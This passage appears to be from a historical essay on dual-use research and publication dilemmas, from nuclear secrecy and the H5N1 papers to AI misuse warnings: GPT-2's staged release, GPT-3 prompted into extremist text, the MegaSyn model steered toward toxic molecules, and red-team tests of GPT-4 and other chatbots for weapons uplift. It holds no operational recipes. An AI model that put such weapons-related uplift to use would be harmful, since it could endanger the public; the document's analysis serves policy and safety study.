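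Volokh's exception for extraordinary harm would begin at tens of thousands of deaths in a single incident. It would not depend on the speaker's purpose, because a well-meaning author can do as much damage as a malicious one. The editors of *The Progressive*, for example, wanted disarmament. The exception also would not depend on how likely the harm was. Volokh recognizes that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would multiply the size of a harm by its probability, but he thinks the probability is too hard for courts to estimate.

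He had a tactical reason for setting the threshold so high. He expected judges to suppress plans for nuclear or biological weapons whatever scholars said, and he wanted them to use a rule about tens of thousands of deaths, which would be much harder to extend to lesser dangers. If a court held instead that technical information deserves less protection than political argument, the next government could use that ruling against papers on computer security.

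Volokh acknowledges that only government employees, contractors and people with official permission could do research in a restricted field. Outsiders would find it harder to judge whether the country's defences were adequate, or whether the law should control particular laboratory equipment. Secrecy might even hinder scientists working on defences more than it hindered attackers.

His exception also requires the speech to give substantial help, and the *Progressive* case shows why this matters. Volokh doubts that Morland's article seriously endangered national security, for much the same reason as the Argonne physicists. A hydrogen bomb easily meets his threshold for harm, but the article may have helped too little in building one to justify suppressing it. The amount of help is often harder to judge than the harm, and it became harder still when the disputes moved to biology.

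### Mousepox and poliovirus

The Federation of American Scientists had told Warren in 1979 that genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish. But biology had no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. In 1985 President Reagan directed the federal government to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted unless it classified them. Dangerous microbes are also harder to guard than plutonium, because many occur in nature and all of them can reproduce.

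In 2001 Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Canberra published a paper about mousepox, which does not infect people. While trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine to control wild mice, they had accidentally made a virus that killed naturally resistant mice and many vaccinated ones. Smallpox is a related virus, so the result suggested that somebody might be able to defeat the smallpox vaccine too. The researchers discussed the danger before publishing and decided it was better to warn people. The *Journal of Virology* accepted the paper, and most of the objections came afterwards. Volokh thought that the paper showed governments a threat they needed to confront, and that hostile scientists might have made the same discovery without it, but that it also made the threat worse.

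The next dispute began in 2002, when Eckard Wimmer's team at Stony Brook, New York, reported in *Science* that it had made infectious poliovirus without a natural virus to copy. The geneticist Craig Venter called the work irresponsible. Dave Weldon, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution criticising the journal's publisher for printing what he regarded as a blueprint for terrorists, but the House never adopted it. Wimmer replied that people needed to know that even an eradicated virus could now be made again. Other virologists were unimpressed because they had long assumed that someone could do this. If they were right, specialists learned little from the paper, though other readers may have learned that making a virus this way was possible.

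Journal editors did not want government to make these decisions. In February 2003 a group of editors and scientists announced that an editor may occasionally conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits, and should then have it modified or refuse to publish it. They did not say how editors, who usually know little about terrorism, should judge this.

### The Fink report and the 1918 virus

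A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, tried to give scientists more to go on. Its chairman was the geneticist Gerald Fink, and people usually call *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) the Fink report. The committee listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that it thought other experts should discuss before anyone carried them out or published them. These were experiments that would

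- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs
- make a microbe more harmful, or a harmless one harmful
- make a disease spread more easily
- let a microbe infect different species
- help a microbe escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon.

The committee wanted local safety committees to review proposed experiments on the list before they began, with a new national board to advise on difficult cases. By the time a paper reaches a journal, the researchers know the result and have often told colleagues about it at conferences, so rejecting the paper may not keep the result secret. The committee did not recommend a law like the Atomic Energy Act. Much of the research on its list also helps scientists prepare for epidemics, and the committee feared that heavy restrictions would drive good researchers away.

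The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, and in 2005 the board reviewed papers on the 1918 influenza virus, which killed perhaps 50 million people. Scientists had already worked out the virus's complete genetic sequence, a government laboratory had recreated the virus, and *Nature* and *Science* were about to publish the papers. The board unanimously supported publication because it thought the work would help researchers understand pandemics and develop drugs and vaccines. It asked only for added text explaining these benefits and the safety precautions. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, complained about the late review and indicated he would have published his journal's paper even if the board had objected, unless the government had classified it.

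After the papers came out, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy called publication "extremely foolish" in the *New York Times* and compared the genetic sequence to the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They thought publishing it was worse than publishing the design of an atomic bomb, because an attacker would not need rare materials such as plutonium. They were right about the materials, but their comparison left out the laboratory skill needed to use a sequence.

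### The H5N1 papers

The board first recommended withholding information in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely passed between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions and omit the details that would let someone repeat the work. Both journals delayed the papers while officials looked for a way to share the details with scientists who had a good reason to see them.

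They did not find a workable one. In February 2012, most participants at a World Health Organization meeting, largely flu specialists, favoured full publication after a delay. The board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts, which made it clearer that Fouchier's altered virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air. Members also heard that the results could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. They voted unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, and both appeared within three months. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to produce this result.

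The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his final manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest and received it. The decision to publish had at first belonged to two editors, but it had come to involve an advisory board, an international health agency and a customs rule for sensitive goods, none of which had a procedure designed for such a decision. The American government responded by requiring earlier review of federally funded work on 15 dangerous agents and toxins, and from 2014 to 2017 it stopped funding some experiments of this kind.

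### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these problems a general name in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some of his categories help explain why the H5N1 dispute was so hard to resolve. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a genetic sequence or a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing to one dangerous possibility among many already public.

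Removing the methods from a paper reduces only the data hazard. By the time the board recommended removing them, newspapers around the world had reported that scientists could make H5N1 spread between mammals. The Nth Country physicists had benefited from a similar idea, because they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. The scientists at Los Alamos had to find that out during the Second World War. Stanford's worry about the hydrogen bomb's mystique is also partly about attention.

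There is some evidence that warnings about a weapon can draw attackers' attention to it. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who became the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that he and his associates had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. This is one man's account, and his organisation never managed a successful biological attack, but it should concern anyone who publicises a danger in the hope of preventing it.

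Bostrom thought a society might be wise to commit itself to almost unlimited freedom of speech and inquiry while admitting that this freedom has costs, and he did not conclude that scientists should keep more secrets. A good reason for such a commitment is that each exception weakens the general norm and makes the next one easier. Volokh had set his threshold at tens of thousands of deaths because he feared this too.

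### Horsepox and the most willing publisher

In January 2018 David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta described in *PLOS ONE* how they had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe no longer exists in nature. Horsepox does not threaten people, but critics objected that a similar approach might bring back smallpox, which the world had eradicated by 1980 and which officially survives in only two laboratories. Gregory Koblentz, a specialist in biological weapons policy, argued that the benefits were too small to justify the risk, as safer smallpox vaccines already existed. Evans and his commercial partner hoped to develop a new one. Evans also said that governments would not take the possibility seriously until someone had shown it was real.

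Two other journals had declined the paper before *PLOS ONE* referred it to a committee on dual-use research, which decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. The committee may have been right, but the sequence shows a weakness in leaving each editor to decide alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a paper should not be published and each of five journals has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly accepting it. If the authors can try all five and the editors judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

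Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). They suggest that a person who could release something dangerous alone should take into account that others in the same position have chosen not to. But a group of timid editors following this advice could suppress a paper that the public needs. The advice also does nothing about authors who skip journals and post their work online.

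### Tacit knowledge in nuclear design

All these disputes rested on the assumption that a reader could use the information. Frank, the editor of the Nth Country report, had doubted this. He told officials that many people after 1945 had imagined an atomic secret that would fit on a few pieces of paper. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but most technical people would find knowledge and understanding much harder to pass on.

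In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that weapon designers depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can learn from a tutor but not from a manual. If every experienced designer died without training a successor, a new generation would have to go through something like the original invention again, even with physics textbooks. People would later argue over whether AI models could supply this tacit knowledge.

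The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* describes their best evidence, which comes from attempts to copy the first American bombs. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of a bomb. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos.

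The difficulty of design was only part of the reason for these delays. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, and the Soviet Union had to do it in an economy wrecked by the war. Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, lists other things a country needs, including chemists, materials specialists, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. It is hard to say how much of any delay came from missing skill rather than from these other needs.

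MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, who insisted that even computer programs with a million lines of code could not replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not claim that the need for tacit knowledge would stop everyone, and their findings did not rule out a crude device built by people prepared to take short cuts. Their argument is strongest for a government that wants reliable weapons, and much weaker for someone who needs only one explosion and does not care exactly how large it is.

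### Biological weapons programmes

In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological threats, investigated what the published account of the poliovirus experiment left out. She found that Wimmer's laboratory relied on skills its members had built up over years of work with the virus. Experienced virologists elsewhere had struggled with part of the procedure, and newcomers learned it by working beside someone who could already do it. The paper, which Weldon had called a blueprint, left out much of what a reader without that training would need.

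Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar conclusion about whole programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). One Soviet plant needed several years to reproduce an anthrax weapon that another had already developed, even with written procedures and some experienced staff. She put much of the blame for such failures on management. People can often fix problems in biological work only by talking to colleagues. Secret programmes keep colleagues apart, and the problem is worse for a group hiding from the police.

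This is good evidence against the claim that anyone who can read a paper can repeat the work. But the Soviet Union eventually succeeded, so the missing skill only delayed it. Most of the programmes also tried to make large, stable quantities of a weapon that does not spread from person to person. Their difficulties may be a poor guide to a contagious disease, which could do great harm without production on that scale.

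### What Aum Shinrikyo could and could not do

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a private group that tried to make both biological and chemical weapons. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). They found that the cult had worked on biological weapons for several years and apparently harmed nobody with them. In 1993 it released anthrax in Tokyo, but used a harmless strain of the kind used to vaccinate animals.

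The cult's chemists did better, making the sarin for the Tokyo subway attack and for an earlier one that killed people in Matsumoto in 1994. But making a small amount in a laboratory did not prepare them for mass production, and their large, expensive factory never worked as planned. Danzig and colleagues concluded that chemical weapons were probably easier for such groups than biological ones, and that tacit knowledge was an obstacle in both. The cult's leaders made things worse by valuing loyalty over competence and keeping projects secret from members who might have spotted mistakes.

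Aum's failure at biology gives sceptics some support, because the cult had money, trained scientists, its own buildings and years in which the police left it alone. But some of its mistakes were avoidable, and a better-run group might not repeat them. Danzig and colleagues compared these efforts to Russian roulette, in which an empty chamber shows only that the player has been lucky so far. The record of one unusual cult cannot settle how likely other groups are to succeed.

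### Skill that people can buy

The usual reply to the argument from tacit knowledge is that people do not need a skill they can buy. Biologists once prepared many of their own materials by hand. Now they often buy a kit with printed instructions or pay a company to read or make DNA, and machines do some of the repetitive work. Gautam Mukunda, Kenneth Oye and Scott Mohr called this process deskilling in *What Rough Beast?* (2009). They expected its effect on security to be small at first and to grow as engineers deliberately made biology easier for people with less training.

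The horsepox work seemed to support them. An expert committee of the World Health Organization noted that it had not required exceptional knowledge or skill, or much time or money. But Evans had spent much of his career working with related viruses, and a newcomer may still fail at a task that requires nothing exceptional of a specialist. Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris argued more generally in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) that a kit can make a single task easier without making it easy to combine many tasks or to work out why one of them has failed.

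Services also give a government or company a chance to intervene. A company that makes DNA can examine an order and ask who the customer is, whereas a journal cannot choose who reads the instructions it publishes. Several large suppliers agreed in 2009 to make these checks, and the American government issued voluntary guidance the following year. However, the protection depends on sellers, and a customer refused by one company may look for another that does not check.

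In 2018 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, advising the Department of Defense, ranked the recreation of known viruses among the most worrying uses of synthetic biology. The committee considered whether the technology worked and whether the instructions were public. It also considered what expertise and resources an attacker would need, whether the result would be usable as a weapon, and how well doctors and governments could limit the damage.

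## The first warnings about AI models, 2018 to 2022

### Digital, physical and political security

In February 2018, a month after the horsepox paper appeared, 26 researchers published a long report on how people might deliberately use AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford with experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the 26.

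The 2018 report covered only AI that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years. At the time, this mostly meant systems that did one job, such as recognising faces or imitating a voice. No model could yet act as a general tutor, and in most of its scenarios AI does part of the attacker's work instead of teaching him how to do it.

The report sorts these scenarios by what the attacker damages. Digital security covers computers and data. In one invented story, criminals use software to learn from a woman's online profile that she likes model trains, then send her an infected brochure for a train set to steal her password. Physical security covers attacks on people and objects, such as an office cleaning robot that carries a bomb and recognises a finance minister's face. Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked videos. The researchers worried most about authoritarian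 governments using these.

Much of the argument is about scale. A fraudster can send a crude message to many people, or he can research a few victims and write to each personally, which works better but takes skilled labour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in 10,000 falls for a crude message and one in 20 for a personal one. A fraudster who can send 10,000 crude messages or write 20 personal ones in a day will catch about one victim either way. With software that writes 10,000 personal messages a day, he would catch about 500. He needs no new knowledge to do this, because he already knew how to deceive people and lacked only the time.

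Brundage and colleagues foresaw something like uplift to novices. They worried that AI would give unskilled people abilities that had previously required expertise, and gave the example of a long-range rifle that aims itself. They also asked AI researchers to adopt practices from other dual-use fields, such as assessing the risks of some work before publishing it. The scenarios were illustrations, and the report did not estimate how likely any of them was.

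### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried something close to this advice a year later. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and fill social media with automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

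Larger versions generally wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI could study what people did with a weaker model before deciding whether to release a stronger one. It also wanted to give the public time to get used to trusting written text a little less. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, describes the delay as an attempt to gain time.

During those months OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse but no direct evidence of it. The discussions had declined by May, and those taking part seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues suspected that news coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussions, which would make them a small case of Bostrom's attention hazard. They concluded that unskilled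 people and moderately skilled programmers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought. They could not conclude this about governments and sophisticated criminals, who do not make plans on public forums, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, used GPT-2 to continue a real *New York Times* story and asked people whether the results were credible. Readers gave text from the two largest versions about the same credibility rating as the genuine article, roughly 75 per cent, and text from the 355-million-parameter version about 66 per cent. But the researchers had picked the most readable three or four of every 20 outputs, so the results showed what the model could do with a human editor. In a later, fully automated test, the 1.5-billion version improved on the 774-million version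 mainly in its best outputs, and less on average.

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused it of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing the work. Others suspected a publicity stunt. The group that built Grover, a similar model, argued that releasing such models would help people defend themselves against fake news, because the model that wrote it was also the best at recognising it. Solaiman and colleagues disputed the claim about recognition, because a different kind of model, which could not write text, identified GPT-2's output with about 95 per cent accuracy.

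OpenAI's findings partly support the critics, since it had looked for misuse and found almost none. But the public did not have the full model during those nine months, so the findings could not show what would have happened if OpenAI had released it in February.

The delay could also work only if nobody else built the same model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, made his own copy and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show it could be done. OpenAI eventually accepted that secrecy would not work, because it had already described the method and any motivated group could repeat it.

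GPT-2 matters more for the practice it started than for any harm it did. Machine-learning researchers had commonly published their models with their papers. OpenAI instead released GPT-2 in stages, based on a forecast of misuse and on evidence gathered between stages. The Fink committee had thought that journals considered dangers too late, but a developer can consider them before anyone outside has the model. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and it chose which outsiders could examine the larger versions. The Stanford report proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not lose access for reporting unflattering findings.

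The Grover team also released its model in steps, and the software company Salesforce published a risk analysis with its own model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a less successful staged release in 2022. The company Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and intended to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

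### GPT-3 and extremist text

In 2020, OpenAI hosted its next model, GPT-3, and let approved users send it text, rather than releasing the weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent student essays and con artists' cover stories as examples of possible misuse. All of these depend on somebody writing a lot of plausible prose, and the paper warns that a model could remove that bottleneck.

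Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who study terrorism at the Middlebury Institute in California, tested one such use. They had already trained GPT-2 to imitate the manifestos of mass murderers. The training took 10 to 12 hours of computing, and afterward everything the model wrote sounded like a manifesto, whatever they asked for. For *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020), they only had to begin their request to GPT-3 with a few examples of the kind of text they wanted.

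McGuffie and Newhouse first asked GPT-3 plain questions about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, and got mostly neutral and accurate answers. Asked whether the anonymous figure behind the theory was really a military intelligence official, the model replied that there was no evidence for it. When they put three conspiratorial questions and answers before the same questions, the model answered yes. It also wrote forum conversations among several imaginary neo-Nazis, antisemitic comments in Russian, and manifestos for various ideologies. To avoid showing only the model's best work, they printed results from their first or second attempt. Its knowledge was good but uneven, and one answer wrongly described the commander of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, as a member of parliament.

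McGuffie and Newhouse judged GPT-3's output against four features that earlier research had associated with online radicalisation: a strong group identity for readers, the appearance of a large and active movement, anonymous participation, and repetition of the same narratives. They found that the model could produce text of this kind and concluded that, without safeguards, extremists would probably use similar models successfully.

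This is good evidence that extremist text had become easy to produce, but not that the text would radicalise anybody. The experiment did not test the text on readers. McGuffie and Newhouse recommended a survey on whether people would find such text believable and be influenced by it, and later researchers ran large experiments on persuasion by AI. McGuffie and Newhouse also did not compare GPT-3's output with a baseline. Extremists already had plenty of propaganda written by people, enough that a newcomer to one of their forums could read it for months. McGuffie and Newhouse noted that extremists are suspicious of outsiders and might distrust text that a machine could have written. The Justice Department had faced a similar gap in its evidence on bomb manuals.

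### A taxonomy of language-model harms

By 2021 researchers had written about so many possible harms that a group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to classify them. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into six areas, one of which is malicious use. The others include discrimination, misinformation, and harms to the environment and the economy. If a model gives a patient false medical advice, the paper's scheme treats this as misinformation because the user meant no harm. If someone uses a model to produce the same advice in order to deceive people, it is disinformation and falls under malicious use.

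Malicious use has four parts. People might use a language model to

- make disinformation cheaper and more effective
- commit fraud or manipulate particular victims
- write code for cyberattacks
- carry out surveillance and censorship.

Another of the six areas is called "information hazards". Weidinger and colleagues used Bostrom's term mainly for models that reveal private or otherwise sensitive facts about people and organisations, though a reader worried about instructions for weapons might have looked there first.

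*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines dozens of earlier lists, used this taxonomy as its starting point, partly because other researchers had cited it so often. The repository's copy marks cheaper disinformation as a harm already observed. But the emphasis changed within a few years. The misuse section of *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, begins with biological weapons, followed by cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Some companies eventually dropped persuasion from the dangers they formally track.

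Persuasion was a sensible worry in 2021. Models could write fluent prose but were unreliable about technical facts, and a single error may make a recipe useless but leave a propaganda post effective. Kreps and McCain found that readers often explained away GPT-2's mistakes because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

### A drug-discovery model in reverse

The early warning about AI and chemical weapons that attracted the most attention concerned drug-discovery software, not a language model. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for new medicines. In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a conference about how such technology could be misused. Sean Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*,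 reproduce part of the paper he published in 2022 with Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi. They admitted that they had never considered misuse before, because they worked on computers and handled no dangerous substances.

The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules. Other models score each proposal, and the scores guide the next round. A program for designing medicines normally scores a molecule higher for its predicted effect on a disease and lower if it is likely to be poisonous. Urbina and colleagues made MegaSyn reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, on the company's own server, it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, along with new molecules that the scoring model predicted would be even more toxic.

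Designs for toxic molecules had become very easy to generate. The company had built MegaSyn for its ordinary business, other people could download similar software, and the essential change was to what the program rewarded. MegaSyn's output included VX, which was not in the training data. This suggests that the search could find real poisons, but the researchers had deliberately steered it towards compounds of that kind, so VX is weaker evidence that the thousands of unfamiliar molecules were also toxic.

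Nobody made or tested any of those 40,000 molecules. A computer model predicted their toxicity, but any of them might be impossible to make, fall apart in storage or be much less poisonous than predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer research, argues that the hazard lies in how easily the researchers redirected the program, whether or not these particular molecules are toxic.

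Specialists in chemical weapons were less alarmed than the newspapers. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, called the experiment a wake-up call, but pointed out that an attacker would find a known weapon easier to make than an untried one, and that a new poison used as a weapon would still be illegal under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They worked at Spiez or its partner institute in Zurich, and Invernizzi contributed to both this paper and the one on the experiment, so this was partly the organisers' own assessment. Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear unreasonable and said the world already had enough chemical weapons.

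It is also unclear who would gain from a list of candidates. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* divides possible attackers by their resources. Ordinary people have no laboratory and could do little with a diagram of a new molecule. A government can hire chemists and build its own models. Committed groups with some equipment and knowledge fall in between, and the paper's example is Aum Shinrikyo. But Aum already had a design that worked, and more designs would not have helped it make sarin in quantity or release it effectively.

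Urbina and colleagues withheld details of their method. Spiez Laboratory checked the paper before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more. The work still drew wide publicity. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the researchers briefed the White House science office, and Ekins lists dozens of other talks and interviews, and a phone call from the FBI. He later wondered whether they should have done the work. His recommendations included putting new users on a waiting list, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

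### Design tools and chatbots

MegaSyn and GPT-3 are both generative AI models, but a language model like GPT-3 responds to ordinary written requests with text, while a chemical or biological design tool like MegaSyn takes a set of desired properties and produces a structure or a sequence, often with a score. Design tools don't give users advice on buying equipment or on what to do when an experiment fails.

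Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argues that chatbots and biological design tools create different risks. Chatbots may mainly help novices, especially once they can assist with laboratory work, while biological design tools could make worse weapons possible. He thinks together they might make biological weapons both more harmful and more widely available.

Safeguards for chatbots do not carry over easily to programs like MegaSyn. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse a question about poisons, because the question often gives some clue to what the user wants. MegaSyn's users changed what it rewarded rather than asking it for a weapon, and a program of this kind cannot distinguish a toxicologist from a poisoner. The developer cannot simply remove its ability to predict toxicity, because chemists need that to avoid harming patients. Biologists face the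 same problem. During the Covid pandemic they used models trained on proteins to predict how the virus might escape immunity, which helped people developing vaccines but would also interest someone trying to defeat one.

There are also far more design tools to supervise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Most probably pose little danger, but no single company could control access to them all as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Sandbrink recommends testing models before release and restricting access to some tools. He also wants every company that makes DNA to screen its orders, which would check designs when somebody tries to have them made, whichever program produced them.

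## Why capable models were treated as a different hazard, 2023 to 2024

### The GPT-4 tests

By the time Sandbrink published these recommendations in June 2023, OpenAI had already checked whether GPT-4 could help people get weapons. In August 2022 it began recruiting outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour in early versions of the model, a practice known as red-teaming. It described the results in March 2023 in a system card, a document about a model's abilities, risks and safeguards, which is part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The system card had a section on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, whereas OpenAI's 2020 list of possible misuses of GPT-3 had ranged from spam to fraudulent student essays.

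The testers researched the same set of questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines. They finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, and the answers were no less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to find public but obscure information and present it in terms a non-expert could understand. It expected this ability would most help individuals and groups without scientific training. The testers also found that the model could usefully criticise plans they proposed.

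GPT-4's answers were often vague, impractical or wrong, especially when they were long or when a tester asked for instructions with many steps. It repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI trained the released version to refuse many dangerous requests. The company also wrote that access to GPT-4 was not enough to produce a weapon, because someone would still need laboratory equipment and materials that are hard to buy.

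OpenAI gave its claim a baseline by comparing the model with search engines, but it published no scores, and the testers chose the questions themselves. The testers were also specialists, who can recognise a wrong answer that a novice might follow, and OpenAI noted that GPT-4's wrong answers often sounded persuasive. The time experts saved may therefore be a poor guide to how much a beginner would gain. The testers did not estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for this purpose.

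OpenAI acknowledged that its way of choosing experts favoured risks already "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". This partly explains why weapons became prominent in 2023. Models had improved, but companies had also begun to ask weapons specialists what worried them.

### An hour in an MIT classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Three groups of three or four students, none with graduate training in science, had an hour to find out whether GPT-4 and several other chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses, pointed the students to published laboratory methods and advised them on obtaining what they would need. They seldom refused, and one group met no refusals.

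Soice and colleagues wrote in the paper's summary that these results suggest language models will make viruses capable of causing a pandemic "widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identify them. They were more cautious in the rest of the paper, where they admitted that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process and thought that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic. They attributed this more to the lack of a publicly known virus that would work than to any limit of the chatbots. That lack was also why they considered the paper safe to publish.

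They called their work "a qualitative classroom exercise", not a rigorous experiment, and it cannot show uplift. No group used only a search engine, and the students could search the web on their own devices while they used the chatbots. They had also heard experts lecture on biological risks, an advantage a real novice would not have. Nobody tested any of the advice in a laboratory. The paper also weakens its own case by describing the published methods as so detailed that a student would hardly need a chatbot to explain them. If so, the chatbots mainly helped the students find the methods.

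The exercise did show that the safeguards of the time were weak. Soice and colleagues recommended that outside specialists test large models before release, and that every company making DNA screen its orders. They also wanted developers to leave the most dangerous biology papers out of the training data, which they estimated were less than 1 per cent of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Leaving them out would avoid the difficulty of removing an ability after training, but would make the model somewhat less useful in virology.

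### Amodei's testimony to the Senate

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, presented the warning to a US Senate subcommittee. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes a six-month study that Anthropic carried out with biosecurity experts. He wrote that some steps in causing biological harm require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The study found that AI systems could supply this knowledge for some steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He warned of a substantial risk that within two or three years, systems without proper safeguards would be able to fill in all the missing pieces.

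Amodei gave the senators his results only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered them private briefings. He said the officials and researchers he had already briefed found the results disquieting. There are good reasons not to publish a list of the steps a model can help with, but outsiders had to trust a summary, as they still do with the Nth Country physicists' bomb design. Senators of both parties were alarmed anyway, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

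The forecast was based on growth in computing. Amodei said that developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that the efficiency of training methods roughly doubled annually. Multiplying these rates gives growth of about 6 to 20 times a year. He treated the product as a rough measure of a system's power, but he offered no way to tell from it whether a system could supply a particular missing step. A model trained with 100 times as much computing will probably be better at biology, but that does not show whether it will be good enough at the hardest part of making a weapon.

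In January 2026 he wrote that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process. By his account, the forecast was close to being right after two and a half years but had not clearly come true.

### How a model differs from a manual

The evidence from 2023 was thin, but it supported an argument that did not depend entirely on that year's models. A manual and a human tutor each have some of the qualities a plotter would want, and a sufficiently capable model might have all of them.

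One of these qualities is the ability to gather information. William Powell collected the material for *The Anarchist Cookbook* once, without knowing who would read it. A search engine finds pages for each new question, but the user still has to read them, compare them and decide which to believe. A model can do most of that work and return a single answer. The GPT-4 tests are direct evidence that this helps with the early steps, such as choosing a weapon and planning how to make it. The time saved matters most to someone who would otherwise give up, and little to a plotter who is prepared to spend a year on his plan.

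A model can also answer follow-up questions. A manual offers no further explanation to a reader who does not understand it, and a search engine is of little use to someone who does not know the right term to search for. A model can explain the term at a beginner's or a chemist's level and change its advice when the user's circumstances change, much as Christopher Arthur adapted his lesson to his pupil's house. This helps where general instructions do not fit the user's situation, and it lets more people follow them.

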